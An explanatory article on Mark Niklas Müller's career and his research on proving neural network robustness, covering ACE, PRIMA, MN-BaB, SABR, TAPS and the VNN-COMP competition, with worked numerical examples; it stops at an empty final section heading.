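# The Career and Research of Mark Niklas Müller

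## From aerospace engineering to neural network verification, 2014 to 2021

Mark Niklas Müller is a computer scientist who has worked on mathematical guarantees for neural networks and, more recently, on AI systems that fix software bugs. He is chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, which builds coding agents for this purpose. Most of his research dates from his years at ETH Zurich, where Martin Vechev supervised his doctorate. His best-known papers there deal with how to prove that a small change to an input cannot change a network's answer. The publication list on his ETH Zurich page includes PRIMA and MN-BaB, two programs that look for such proofs, and SABR, a way of training networks so that the proofs are easier to find. Nearly all of this is joint work.

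Müller came to neural network verification from aerospace engineering. His ETH profile lists a bachelor's degree (October 2014 to April 2018) and a master's degree (October 2018 to October 2020), both from the University of Stuttgart. He won the Airbus Defence & Space Award for the best bachelor's degree and the LRT Award for the best master's degree. From July 2017 to July 2018, he worked as an aerodynamicist on a placement with the Mercedes Formula One team in Brackley, England. He then did a short data science internship at Bosch Rexroth in the autumn of 2018, followed by ten months as a working student at Porsche.

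In September 2019 he went to ETH as a visiting student in computer science, and he stayed until October 2020, the month in which his Stuttgart master's ended. His doctorate ran from January 2021 to April 2024, with a summer at the London quantitative research firm G-Research in 2023. He then stayed on as a postdoc; the alumni list on SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page has him in that post and at LogicStar at the same time. (The company's own team page, LogicStar's *The Story Behind Our Expertise*, credits him with industry collaborations with Porsche, Mercedes, Airbus and SBB, the Swiss railway. Porsche and Mercedes are also employers from his student years, so the list may mix jobs with research projects.)

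Vechev leads ETH's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). According to his SRI Lab page, he earned his doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's research centre in New York from 2007 to 2011. His background is in programming languages, a field that commonly uses abstract interpretation to check programs. This method computes a simple set containing every state a program could reach and checks that set, instead of running the program on every possible input. In 2018 Vechev and his colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in a system named AI2. By the end of Müller's first year at ETH, the lab had extended this work with tighter abstractions, guarantees against geometric changes to an image, and new training methods, as listed on its *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page.

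### Adversarial examples and verification

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel in each colour and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a wrong class gets the highest score. The change can be too small for a person to notice. The perturbation radius, written ε, sets how large the change may be, and for images it is usually a limit per pixel. A common choice is 2/255, which allows a change of up to two steps in either direction on the 256-level brightness scale of digital images.

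There are far too many permitted changes to try them all. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number can stay the same or move by one or two steps in either direction, there are 5 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. An attack searches these pictures by following the network's gradients towards higher error. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network can be fooled, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is safe, because the attack may have been too weak.

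Verification aims to prove that a network is robust. For an input x with correct class t, the network is robust if class t gets the highest score for every x' within distance ε of x. If the score difference y_i − y_t stays below zero over that whole region for every wrong class i, no adversarial example exists there. The usual reason for wanting this certainty, given by Kwiatkowska and Zhang in *When to Trust AI*, is that neural networks are being introduced into autonomous systems and medical diagnosis, and some of their failures are avoidable.

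The simplest verification method is Box propagation, or interval bound propagation (IBP). It pushes the whole input region through the network one layer at a time, keeping only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SABR, represents each interval by its centre and radius, so the propagation rules are short.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. If the incoming box has centre x and radius δ, the outgoing box has centre Wx + b and radius |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The radius uses absolute values because each input may move in either direction, so in the worst case every input moves whichever way pushes the output furthest, and the contributions add up.

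A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the new lower bound l = max(0, centre − radius) and upper bound u = max(0, centre + radius). The new centre and radius are (u + l)/2 and (u − l)/2.

A very small network is enough to show both how this works and how it fails. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each somewhere in [−1, 1]. It has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and both compute the same thing, ReLU(x1 + x2). Its output is d = h1 − h2 − 0.5. Read d as the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the network is correct if d is below 0. Box propagation gives:

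| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| d = h1 − h2 − 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | [−2.5, 1.5] |

The two hidden neurons are always equal, so they cancel, and d is −0.5 whatever the inputs are. The network is correct everywhere, but Box cannot prove it because its upper bound is 1.5, which is above zero.

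The intervals for h1 and h2 are exact, since each neuron takes every value from 0 to 2. The error comes in at the last step. Reaching 1.5 would require h1 to be 2 while h2 is 0, which never happens, but two separate intervals cannot record that the neurons move together. Worse, the user cannot tell this result from the result for a network that really is vulnerable, because the upper bound is above zero in both cases. Müller, Eckert and colleagues draw a similar example, also with only a few neurons, in which the true maximum of the score difference is −0.3 and Box gives 0.6. In deeper networks, the errors of one layer feed into the next and build up quickly.

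### Two kinds of accuracy, two kinds of training

Standard accuracy, also called natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness within the perturbation radius. A better verifier can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the network's weights. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are truly robust. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Accurate* that attacks give an upper bound, because an input on which an attack fails may still have an undiscovered adversarial example.

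Ordinary training produces networks that are neither robust nor easy to verify. In principle, the remedy is to adjust the weights so that the loss (the error measure that training reduces) is small even at the worst point of the region around each training input. Finding that point exactly is intractable, so researchers approximate the worst-case loss from below or above.

Adversarial training approximates it from below. For each training input, an attack takes several small steps within the permitted region in the direction that raises the loss, and the network then trains on the final point. The resulting networks usually hold up well against known attacks, but they remain hard to verify, and stronger or different attacks sometimes break them.

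Certified training approximates the worst case from above by computing bounds such as those in the table and putting the upper bound into the loss. In the small example, with the standard cross-entropy loss ln(1 + e^d), adversarial training would use a loss of about 0.47, since d is −0.5 at every point an attack could find. Certified training with Box would use d = 1.5 and a loss of about 1.70. Most of that loss is an artefact of the relaxation, but training still adjusts the weights to reduce it. This makes the network's Box bounds tight enough to be useful for verification, and the method takes little compute. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal et al., 2019) used it to reach the best verified accuracy of the time for a single network. However, tightening the bounds leaves the weights less free to fit the data, and standard accuracy drops severely.

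### "Certify or Predict"

Müller's first paper, *Certify or Predict*, addressed that drop. He wrote it with Vechev and Mislav Balunović, then another of Vechev's doctoral students, and it appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, in the first half of 2021. His doctorate had only begun that January, so the work very likely goes back to his time as a visiting student. The paper's method uses two networks and chooses which should answer each input, instead of trying to make one network both accurate and provable.

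Their architecture, ACE, has three parts. The core network is any accurate modern classifier, such as an EfficientNet or a ResNet, used as it is and without retraining. The certification network is smaller, and certified training has made it provable. The third part is a selector, which outputs 1 or 0 for each input. Horváth and colleagues write the combination as a single formula:

F_ACE(x) = F_Select(x) · F_Certify(x) + (1 − F_Select(x)) · F_Core(x)

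If the selector outputs 1, the input goes to the certification network; if it outputs 0, the input goes to the core network. The selector predicts how hard an input will be to certify, and the paper describes two ways to build it. One is a separate small network that learns the yes-or-no decision directly. The other uses the entropy of the certification network's output, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class and high when it is spread out. Inputs with entropy below a chosen threshold go to the certification network. Horváth and colleagues report that the separate network did much better in this setting. The instructions for SRI Lab's *ACE* code recommend starting the selection network from a copy of the trained certification network and, for the entropy version, retraining the certification network with an extra entropy term in its loss.

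A proof for this system must show that the certification network gives the right class for every input within the radius and that the selector outputs 1 for all of them. If only the first were proved, an attacker might find a small change that flips the selector and sends the altered image to the unverified core network. One could in principle try to verify the core network too, and the code does so by default, but SRI Lab advises switching this off because core networks are large, have had no certified training, and usually cannot be verified.

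On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% standard accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. They describe this as the first result to combine such high accuracy with non-trivial certified robustness. Earlier methods with similar certified accuracy lost much more standard accuracy.

The selector's threshold also works as a dial between the two goals, and the clearest numbers for it come from the follow-up a year later. There Horváth and colleagues rebuilt the system around randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantees hold with high probability instead of with certainty, but it copes with far larger networks, and so they could use ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. With the threshold at zero every image went to the core network: 83.4% correct, nothing certified. Raising it to 0.1 cost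 3.4 points of standard accuracy and brought certified accuracy from zero to 28.2%. Sending every image to the smoothed network brought it to 42.2%, but standard accuracy was then only 57.2%. (The radius here was 1.0 in Euclidean distance over the whole image, so these figures are not comparable with the ones for CIFAR-10.)

Of all the CIFAR-10 test images, 90.1% were classified correctly, but 62.6% were classified correctly without a proof of robustness. Some of these may well be robust, but the method cannot identify which. Users also cannot choose which images get guarantees. The method certifies the images that are easy to certify, and there is no particular reason why those should be the images on which a mistake would be serious.

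Even where there is a certificate, it covers only changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and not, for example, a rotated picture. When the network is in use and nobody knows the right label, the certificate shows only that the network would give the same answer for every nearby image, and that answer could still be wrong.

The obvious way to shrink the unproven share is to use a larger, more capable certification network, but the verifiers available in 2021 made this difficult. In 2022, Horváth, Müller and colleagues wrote that methods with deterministic guarantees scaled so poorly to large networks that ACE's performance on harder tasks was "severely limited".

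## Building more precise verifiers, 2021 to 2023

When a verifier cannot prove that a robust network is robust, it is usually because its relaxation is too loose. Box failed this way on the small network with output d = h1 − h2 − 0.5. Between 2021 and 2023, Müller and his coauthors built two verifiers with tighter relaxations. PRIMA encloses the values that neurons can take in a tighter shape. MN-BaB uses the same tighter shapes and also splits hard problems into easier cases.

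### Why bounding neurons one at a time loses precision

Box keeps no link between a neuron's input and its output. The triangle relaxation does. Suppose a ReLU has input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph bends at zero, and the smallest convex shape around that graph is a triangle with the sides h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Convexity matters because a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then find the worst case efficiently. (A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is just a straight line and needs no relaxation.)

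In the example, z = x1 + x2 runs from −2 to 2, so the upper side of the triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1. If z is 2, both neurons must now be 2, which rules out Box's worst case of h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. But at z = 0, where both neurons actually output 0, the triangle allows each of them any value from 0 to 1. The linear program therefore gets a maximum d of 0.5, at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. This is better than Box's 1.5 but still above zero, so there is no proof.

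The triangle is already the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU, so no other convex shape can be more precise. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) points out that the resulting error can grow exponentially with network depth.

### PRIMA

A verifier can get past the barrier by bounding several neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, partly from the same lab, did this for ReLUs in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). The tightest convex shape for a group of neurons is the convex hull of all the input and output values that the group can produce together. In the example, the possible values of (z, h1, h2) run from (−2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0) and then to (2, 2, 2). All of them satisfy h1 = h2, so every point in their hull does too. With that joint constraint,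 d is exactly −0.5, which proves the property.

The trouble is the cost. Computing the exact hull for a whole layer takes time exponential in the number of neurons, and even a group of four ReLUs can take several minutes. The 2019 method could therefore afford only a few groups with little overlap, and it missed many dependencies between neurons in different groups. PRIMA, which appeared in January 2022 at POPL, a leading programming languages conference, approximates the hull quickly enough to use many overlapping groups, typically of three or four neurons. It works as follows:

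1. For each group, PRIMA encloses the possible inputs in an octahedron, whose sides limit sums and differences of the inputs as well as each input alone. Three neurons need 26 such constraints. In the example, two of the constraints record that h1 and h2 receive the same input, which a plain box would lose.
2. It splits this region by the sign of each input. Three ReLUs give up to eight pieces, and within a piece every ReLU is a straight line, so its output is known exactly.
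3. It adds the neurons' outputs one at a time, merging pairs of pieces into their convex hull at each stage, until one shape ties together all the inputs and outputs of the group.
4. It adds the constraints from all groups to a linear program that encodes the whole network, and a solver looks for the worst case.

Merging is the slowest step. The classical method adds one constraint at a time, and the number of corner points can grow very quickly. PRIMA adds all the constraints at once and may miss some corners. It works in a dual representation, where corners and faces swap roles, so a missed corner means a missing face in the final shape. The shape can then be slightly too large but never too small, so PRIMA loses some precision but any proof it gives is still valid.

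Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 20% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on Sigmoid networks and 34% more on Tanh networks. Sigmoid and Tanh are smooth S-shaped alternatives to ReLU. The tables in the paper's first version (2021) show that these figures are percentage points. On the Tanh network with the largest gain, PRIMA verified 52 of 100 handwritten digits, while DeepPoly, which bounds neurons one at a time, verified 18. On the Sigmoid network with the largest gain, PRIMA verified 73 and DeepPoly verified 43.

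PRIMA took three to four and a half minutes per image on these networks, though, while DeepPoly needed about a second or less. The experimenters also chose perturbation radii at which DeepPoly would verify fewer than half the images. The gains are real, but they require much more computing time.

PRIMA faced stronger rivals in the ReLU comparisons. On one small network with ordinary training, it verified 510 of 1,000 images in about half the time the 2019 method took to verify 441. Attacks showed that at most 842 of the images could be robust, which left 332 undecided. On a network with certified training, PRIMA verified only four more images than the best earlier relaxation. Against β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on GPUs, PRIMA won 57 to 43 on one CIFAR-10 network and lost 43 to 46 on another.

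PRIMA could also analyse an NVIDIA-designed driving network with more than 100,000 neurons that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the certified range of angles was 16.5 degrees wide on average, compared with 19.6 for a faster single-neuron method. This is progress on a realistic architecture, but 16.5 degrees is still a wide range for steering, and the network's average error was over 7 degrees even on unaltered images.

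### MN-BaB

Splitting proves the example without any joint constraint. Where x1 + x2 is positive, both neurons output it unchanged, and where it is negative, both output zero. They cancel in either case, so d is −0.5 in each half. With enough splits, every ReLU in a network becomes linear, and branch and bound can eventually settle any property of this kind, which makes it a complete verifier. PRIMA is incomplete because a violation found by its linear program may be a real counterexample or an artefact of the relaxation.

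However, each split can double the number of cases, so fifty neurons of undecided sign could mean more than a quadrillion. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), Claudio Ferrari, Müller and colleagues reduced that number by using PRIMA's joint constraints within each case. These constraints tighten the bounds, so splitting can stop sooner. Ferrari, then at ETH, was the first author and Müller the second.

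PRIMA's linear program solver ran on ordinary processors and was its main bottleneck, so MN-BaB needed something faster. Its dual optimizer attaches a multiplier γ, zero or larger, to each joint constraint. The multiplier acts as a price for breaking the constraint. In the example, take the constraint h1 − h2 ≤ 0 and subtract γ(h1 − h2) from d. For any point that satisfies the constraint, this can only raise the value, so the maximum of

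(1 − γ)(h1 − h2) − 0.5

is still a valid upper bound on d. The triangles allow h1 − h2 to be as large as 1, so for γ between 0 and 1 the bound is 0.5 − γ. With γ = 0 it is the triangle's 0.5. Once γ passes 0.5 the property is proved, and γ = 1 gives the exact answer, −0.5.

Any non-negative multipliers γ give a valid bound, so the optimizer can stop before finding the best values. It improves them by gradient steps, which GPUs compute efficiently. MN-BaB handles the conditions created by splitting in the same way, using separate multipliers.

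The multipliers also help to choose the next split. A positive γ after optimization marks a constraint that is limiting the bound, so MN-BaB favours the neurons to which such constraints are most sensitive. It also weighs the expected gain of a split against its computing cost. Ferrari and colleagues measured what each part adds on ResNet6-A, a CIFAR-10 network with 84% standard accuracy, at a radius of 1/255:

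| Splitting rule | Joint constraints | Images verified, of 100 | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | No | 30 | 0.4 |
| No splitting | Yes | 39 | 13.2 |
| Earlier rule (BaBSR) | No | 42 | 247.1 |
| Earlier rule (BaBSR) | Yes | 47 | 212.8 |
| MN-BaB's rule with cost adjustment | Yes | 55 | 170.7 |

The joint constraints cut the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude. With the earlier splitting rule, this reduction allowed only five more images to be verified, which suggests that the difficulty rises steeply.

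The paper's main claim is a gain of up to 28% on networks with high accuracy, though Ferrari and colleagues give 26% on the lab's page for the paper. The 28% matches the result on a larger network, ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB verified 23 of 100 images and β-CROWN verified 18. It is a relative gain, unlike PRIMA's percentage points, and equals five images. On ResNet6-A, MN-BaB verified 55 images and β-CROWN 52, and the two tied at 67 on a more heavily regularized network of the same design. There is good evidence that joint constraints help branch and bound, but the evidence for a large lead over β-CROWN is weak.

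### Fixed-point networks and randomized smoothing

Some networks have no fixed number of layers. A monDEQ applies the same operation repeatedly until its values stop changing, then computes its output from that fixed point. Standard abstract interpretation encloses every state that such a loop passes through, although only the last one determines the output. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) introduced CRAFT in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* to enclose only the fixed points. CRAFT passes a set of states through the loop until the new set lies inside the previous one. They proved that the set then contains every possible fixed point, and that further passes keep all of them while usually tightening the set. They also designed a new shape, the CH-Zonotope, so that checking whether one set lies inside another takes little computation.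 Compared with earlier tools for monDEQs, CRAFT was about 100 times faster, handled networks about ten times larger and reached 25% higher certified accuracy. The paper appeared at PLDI, another programming languages conference, in 2023.

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations, but the noise it adds reduces accuracy. The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* cites ACES as one response to this. ACES is the smoothed version of ACE that Horváth and colleagues tested on ImageNet, and its selector has its own smoothing guarantee. Müller's ETH page lists two more smoothing papers from 2022, one on classifiers with reduced variance and one on ensembles of decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split.

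In 2025 Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao, Müller and Vechev criticized a common way of scoring such methods in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The certified radius of an image is the largest change for which the guarantee holds, and the metric averages it over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. This average can mislead because a classifier can score higher while certifying far fewer images. For example, a classifier that certifies 20% of images at radius 3 and none of the rest scores 0.6, while one that certifies 80% at radius 0.7 and none of the rest scores 0.56.

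### VNN-COMP

Developers of verifiers can tune their tools to the benchmarks in their own papers, which makes published comparisons hard to trust. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020 as a remedy. Müller organized the 2022 edition with Christopher Brix, Stanley Bak, Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson. (He was also lead organizer of the second Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning, at the ICML conference in 2023.)

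*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which eleven teams competed on 12 scored benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 100 for a wrong answer, and the two fastest got small bonuses. If tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the other tools' scores were scaled proportionally. The sum over all benchmarks decided the ranking.

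α,β-CROWN, the successor to β-CROWN from a group of American universities, came first, as it had in 2021. MN-BaB came second and VeriNet, from Imperial College London, third. In their review of the competition's early years, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, note that both of the top tools combined branch and bound with extra constraints of a kind that ERAN, the ETH verifier that includes PRIMA, had brought to the competition in 2021. They also caution that the scoring favours tools that support every benchmark.

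Three of the five organizers had tools in the contest: Müller with MN-BaB, Bak with nnenum (fourth) and Brix with Debona (eighth). None of the organizers belonged to the winning team. The published rules contain no separate provision for organizers' entries, which were ranked with everyone else's. Several safeguards applied to all teams: an automatic system ran the tools on rented machines of similar cost, teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public, and every benchmark had to generate its problems at random. SRI Lab paid for the teams' test runs.

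α,β-CROWN still leads. It won again in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. MN-BaB is not among the 13 tools they list. The general recipe has lasted better than the program, since α,β-CROWN continues to combine branch and bound with additional constraints that tighten its bounds. Researchers are still working on the cost of joint constraints, too: *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them for only some of the neurons.

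### Limits of scale and of the proofs

The largest networks in the 2022 competition had about 140 million parameters, but the difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the perturbation radius. Networks trained for high accuracy tend to have many such ReLUs, so splitting one into its on and off cases resolves little. On a handwritten-digit network with certified training, MN-BaB verified 78.3% of images, and attacks showed that at most 78.6% could be robust. On ResNet8-A, it verified only 23 images of a possible 70, at an average of six minutes per image. This is one reason to change the training as well as the verifier, and Müller and his coauthors later used MN-BaB to check networks trained with SABR. Exact analysis is NP-complete, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural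 Network Verification* (2026) notes, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

A robustness proof covers one image and one radius, and for ResNet8-A that radius was only one brightness step. The same tools can check other properties that can be written as linear constraints. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for instance, covers a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the controller must not rate a strong left or right turn as the worst option. Most of what people want from an image classifier has no such formula. Ferrari and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that malicious actors might try to convince regulators that proofs like theirs are enough for real-world conditions, which could leave safety-critical uses with too little regulation.

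Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but software rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct because, until 2026, the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. They have since tightened the check, but for inputs very close to the boundary the verdict can still depend on which software runs the network.

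## Training networks that can be verified, 2022 to 2026

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss. Tighter relaxations usually produce worse networks, although one would expect them to produce better ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović, Maximilian Baader and Vechev (2021) trained the same network with five relaxations on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loosest relaxation, Box, gave the highest certified accuracy, 86.8%, while the tightest, DeepPoly, gave 70.2%. All four authors have also written papers with Müller, whose work on training starts from this puzzle.

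They proved that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, so the problem must lie in the optimization. Training follows gradients, and tight relaxations can make the gradients misleading.

One reason is that their bounds can jump. For example, a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and one adjustable weight w might output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, its smallest possible output is 1. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU's output h from below with one of two straight lines, h ≥ 0 or h ≥ x + w, choosing the one that gives the relaxation the smaller area. When w ≤ 0, it uses h ≥ 0 and gets the correct lower bound of 1. When w > 0, it uses h ≥ x + w and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as soon as w rises above zero. If training has to minimize this bound starting from w = 0.5, it lowers w and the bound falls towards 0. A step that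 takes w to zero or below then raises the bound to 1, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction back.

Tight bounds can also depend on the weights in a complicated way. If the first layer's weights shift along a straight line, Box's bounds change piecewise linearly, while DeepPoly's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

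Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps by deliberately loosening Box and adding artificial jumps to it. With the same amount of loosening, certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with many. Jumps alone can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy, although this result does not show how much of DeepPoly's deficit they cause. The tight relaxations were hard to repair because removing one bad property usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat Box.

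### SABR

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, keeps Box but applies it to a much smaller region. Müller and Franziska Eckert, then a student at ETH, were joint first authors, with Marc Fischer and Vechev. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2023, and Müller lists it as a Spotlight, a distinction for selected papers. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. An eight-step attack searches the whole permitted region, of radius ε, for the point with the highest loss.
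2. SABR places a small box of radius λε around that point. The ratio λ is a fixed setting between 0 and 1.
3. If the small box sticks out of the permitted region, SABR moves its centre inwards until it fits.
4. It propagates the small box through the network with the Box rules, puts the resulting upper bounds on the score differences into the loss, and updates the weights.

If a pixel has brightness 100 and may change by two steps, it ranges from 98 to 102. If the attack ends at 102 and λ is 0.1, the small box has radius 0.2 and its centre moves to 101.8, so it covers 101.6 to 102. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255.

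The small network with output d = h1 − h2 − 0.5, for which Box gave an upper bound of 1.5, shows the effect on the loss. If the attack ends at the corner (1, 1) and λ is 0.1, the small box has its centre at (0.9, 0.9). Both hidden neurons then lie between 1.6 and 2, so the upper bound on d is 2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. The loss is 0.64, compared with 1.70 for IBP and 0.47 for adversarial training.

The SABR loss can underestimate the worst-case loss. With λ = 0.1, the small box covers a tenth of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 10^−3,072 of the region's volume, and the attack may have missed the worst point. The certificates are still valid, because training only chooses the weights, and MN-BaB then verifies the trained network using sound bounds over the full region. If the training loss was too low, MN-BaB will certify fewer images.

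### Why small boxes help

Making a box larger can reduce precision disproportionately. Suppose the input box to a ReLU is centred at −1. With radius 0.5, the input runs from −1.5 to −0.5, the output is always 0, and the output radius is 0. With radius 2, the input runs from −3 to 1, the output runs from 0 to 1, and the output radius is 0.5. Doubling the input radius to 4 triples the output radius to 1.5.

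Trained networks have more inactive ReLUs than active ones, so negative centres are usually more common than positive ones. Müller and colleagues proved that, in this case, the average output radius grows faster than the input radius. The growth factors of successive layers multiply, so a smaller box at the input can lead to a much smaller box at the output.

The position of the box matters as much as its size. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, SABR certified 61.0%. Centring the small box on the original image instead of the attack's result raised standard accuracy by two points but reduced certified accuracy to 27.4%.

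SABR also leaves few ReLUs for the verifier to split. According to Box's bounds, 3.7% of the ReLUs in a SABR network could be either on or off within a radius of 2/255. The figure was 1.2% after IBP training and 65.5% after adversarial training. MN-BaB could therefore determine whether the network was robust on nearly every image. In one evaluation at this radius, it certified 62.57% of images, and attacks showed that at most 65.76% could be robust.

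### Results on CIFAR-10

| Method | Standard accuracy at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Standard accuracy at 8/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, SABR's standard accuracy was about 12 points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy was about 10 points higher. Compared with ACE, Müller's two-network system of 2021, SABR was 11 points lower in standard accuracy and 35 points higher in certified accuracy.

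The comparison with IBP is not quite even. The IBP figures come from an earlier paper that verified its networks with Box, whereas the SABR figures come from MN-BaB. When Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the published IBP network for 8/255, its certified accuracy rose to 35.30%, level with SABR. The gain at that radius is thus about three points of standard accuracy and nothing in certified accuracy. (They had no published IBP network to recheck at 2/255.)

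SortNet, from another research group, builds robustness into the architecture by limiting how far a change in the input can move the output. It beat SABR on both measures at 8/255 but did much worse at 2/255. Each SortNet network is robust in this way to only one type of perturbation.

### TAPS

SABR's boxes start small but still grow from layer to layer. Yuhao Mao, also at ETH, led work with Müller, Fischer and Vechev on a different remedy, TAPS, presented in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023). TAPS divides the network into two parts. It propagates the full region through the first part with Box, which gives a box of intermediate values. It then runs attacks inside that box to find the values that lead to the worst outputs from the second part. Box overestimates the worst case and the attacks underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel.

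Training both parts together is hard because an attack returns a single point, and training the first part requires knowing how that point moves when the edges of the box move. This derivative is not well defined, so TAPS substitutes a simple rule. For each coordinate, the derivative with respect to the lower edge is 1 if the point lies on that edge, and it falls steadily to 0 at the middle of the interval. The same rule applies to the upper edge. COLT, an earlier method by Balunović and Vechev, had no such link between the parts and had to train a network in stages, which took almost two days for four layers.

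TAPS alone did not beat SABR on CIFAR-10. STAPS, which combines the two, was only slightly better than SABR at 2/255, with 79.76% standard and 62.98% certified accuracy, and its certified accuracy at 8/255 was slightly worse than SABR's, at 34.65%. The clearest gain was on TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, where certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.46% to 22.16%.

In a more surprising side experiment on MNIST, they trained a network without the IBP loss, which TAPS normally multiplies by its own loss. Certified accuracy fell from 93.62% to 17.5%, and the average time per image rose from about seven seconds to nearly 14 minutes. The figures without the IBP loss cover only the part of the test set that they could check in two days. Standard accuracy and resistance to attacks were both slightly higher, so the network was probably no less robust, just much harder to verify.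 This suggests that training with an accurate estimate of the worst-case loss is not enough to make a network easy to verify.

### What Box training does to a network

The same four authors then studied why IBP training works at all. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the radius that Box computes layer by layer. A value of 1 means that Box is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are too loose to be useful.

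For networks without ReLUs, the ratio is simple to compute. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal the input x, and the output is the first minus half the second. The output is then x/2, so an input radius of 1 gives a true output radius of 0.5. Box adds the radii of the two contributions, 1 and 0.5, and gets 1.5, so the tightness is one third. Box would be exact if the two contributions had the same sign. In general, Box is exact only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign, which is a severe restriction. With ten inputs and ten outputs, one can freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 overall connections.

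A network starts out far from this condition, with an expected tightness of about 0.06 for random weights and a hidden layer of 500 neurons. IBP training raises the tightness by pushing the weights towards matching signs, which leaves them less free to fit the data. On a four-layer network at 2/255, IBP reached a tightness of 0.80, with 63.0% standard and 51.3% certified accuracy. SABR reached a tightness of only 0.18, but its standard and certified accuracy were higher, at 75.6% and 57.7%. So a network can be provably robust with much lower tightness than IBP produces.

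At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the tightness was 0.95 for SABR and 0.98 for IBP, and their certified accuracies were almost equal. Mao and colleagues found that the size of the propagated box largely determines the tightness. SABR needs much bigger boxes at large radii, so it ends up close to IBP, which probably explains why its advantage shrinks there.

The theory also suggested making networks wider rather than deeper. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%. Müller and his coauthors have since formalized all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

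### Limits on what relaxations can express

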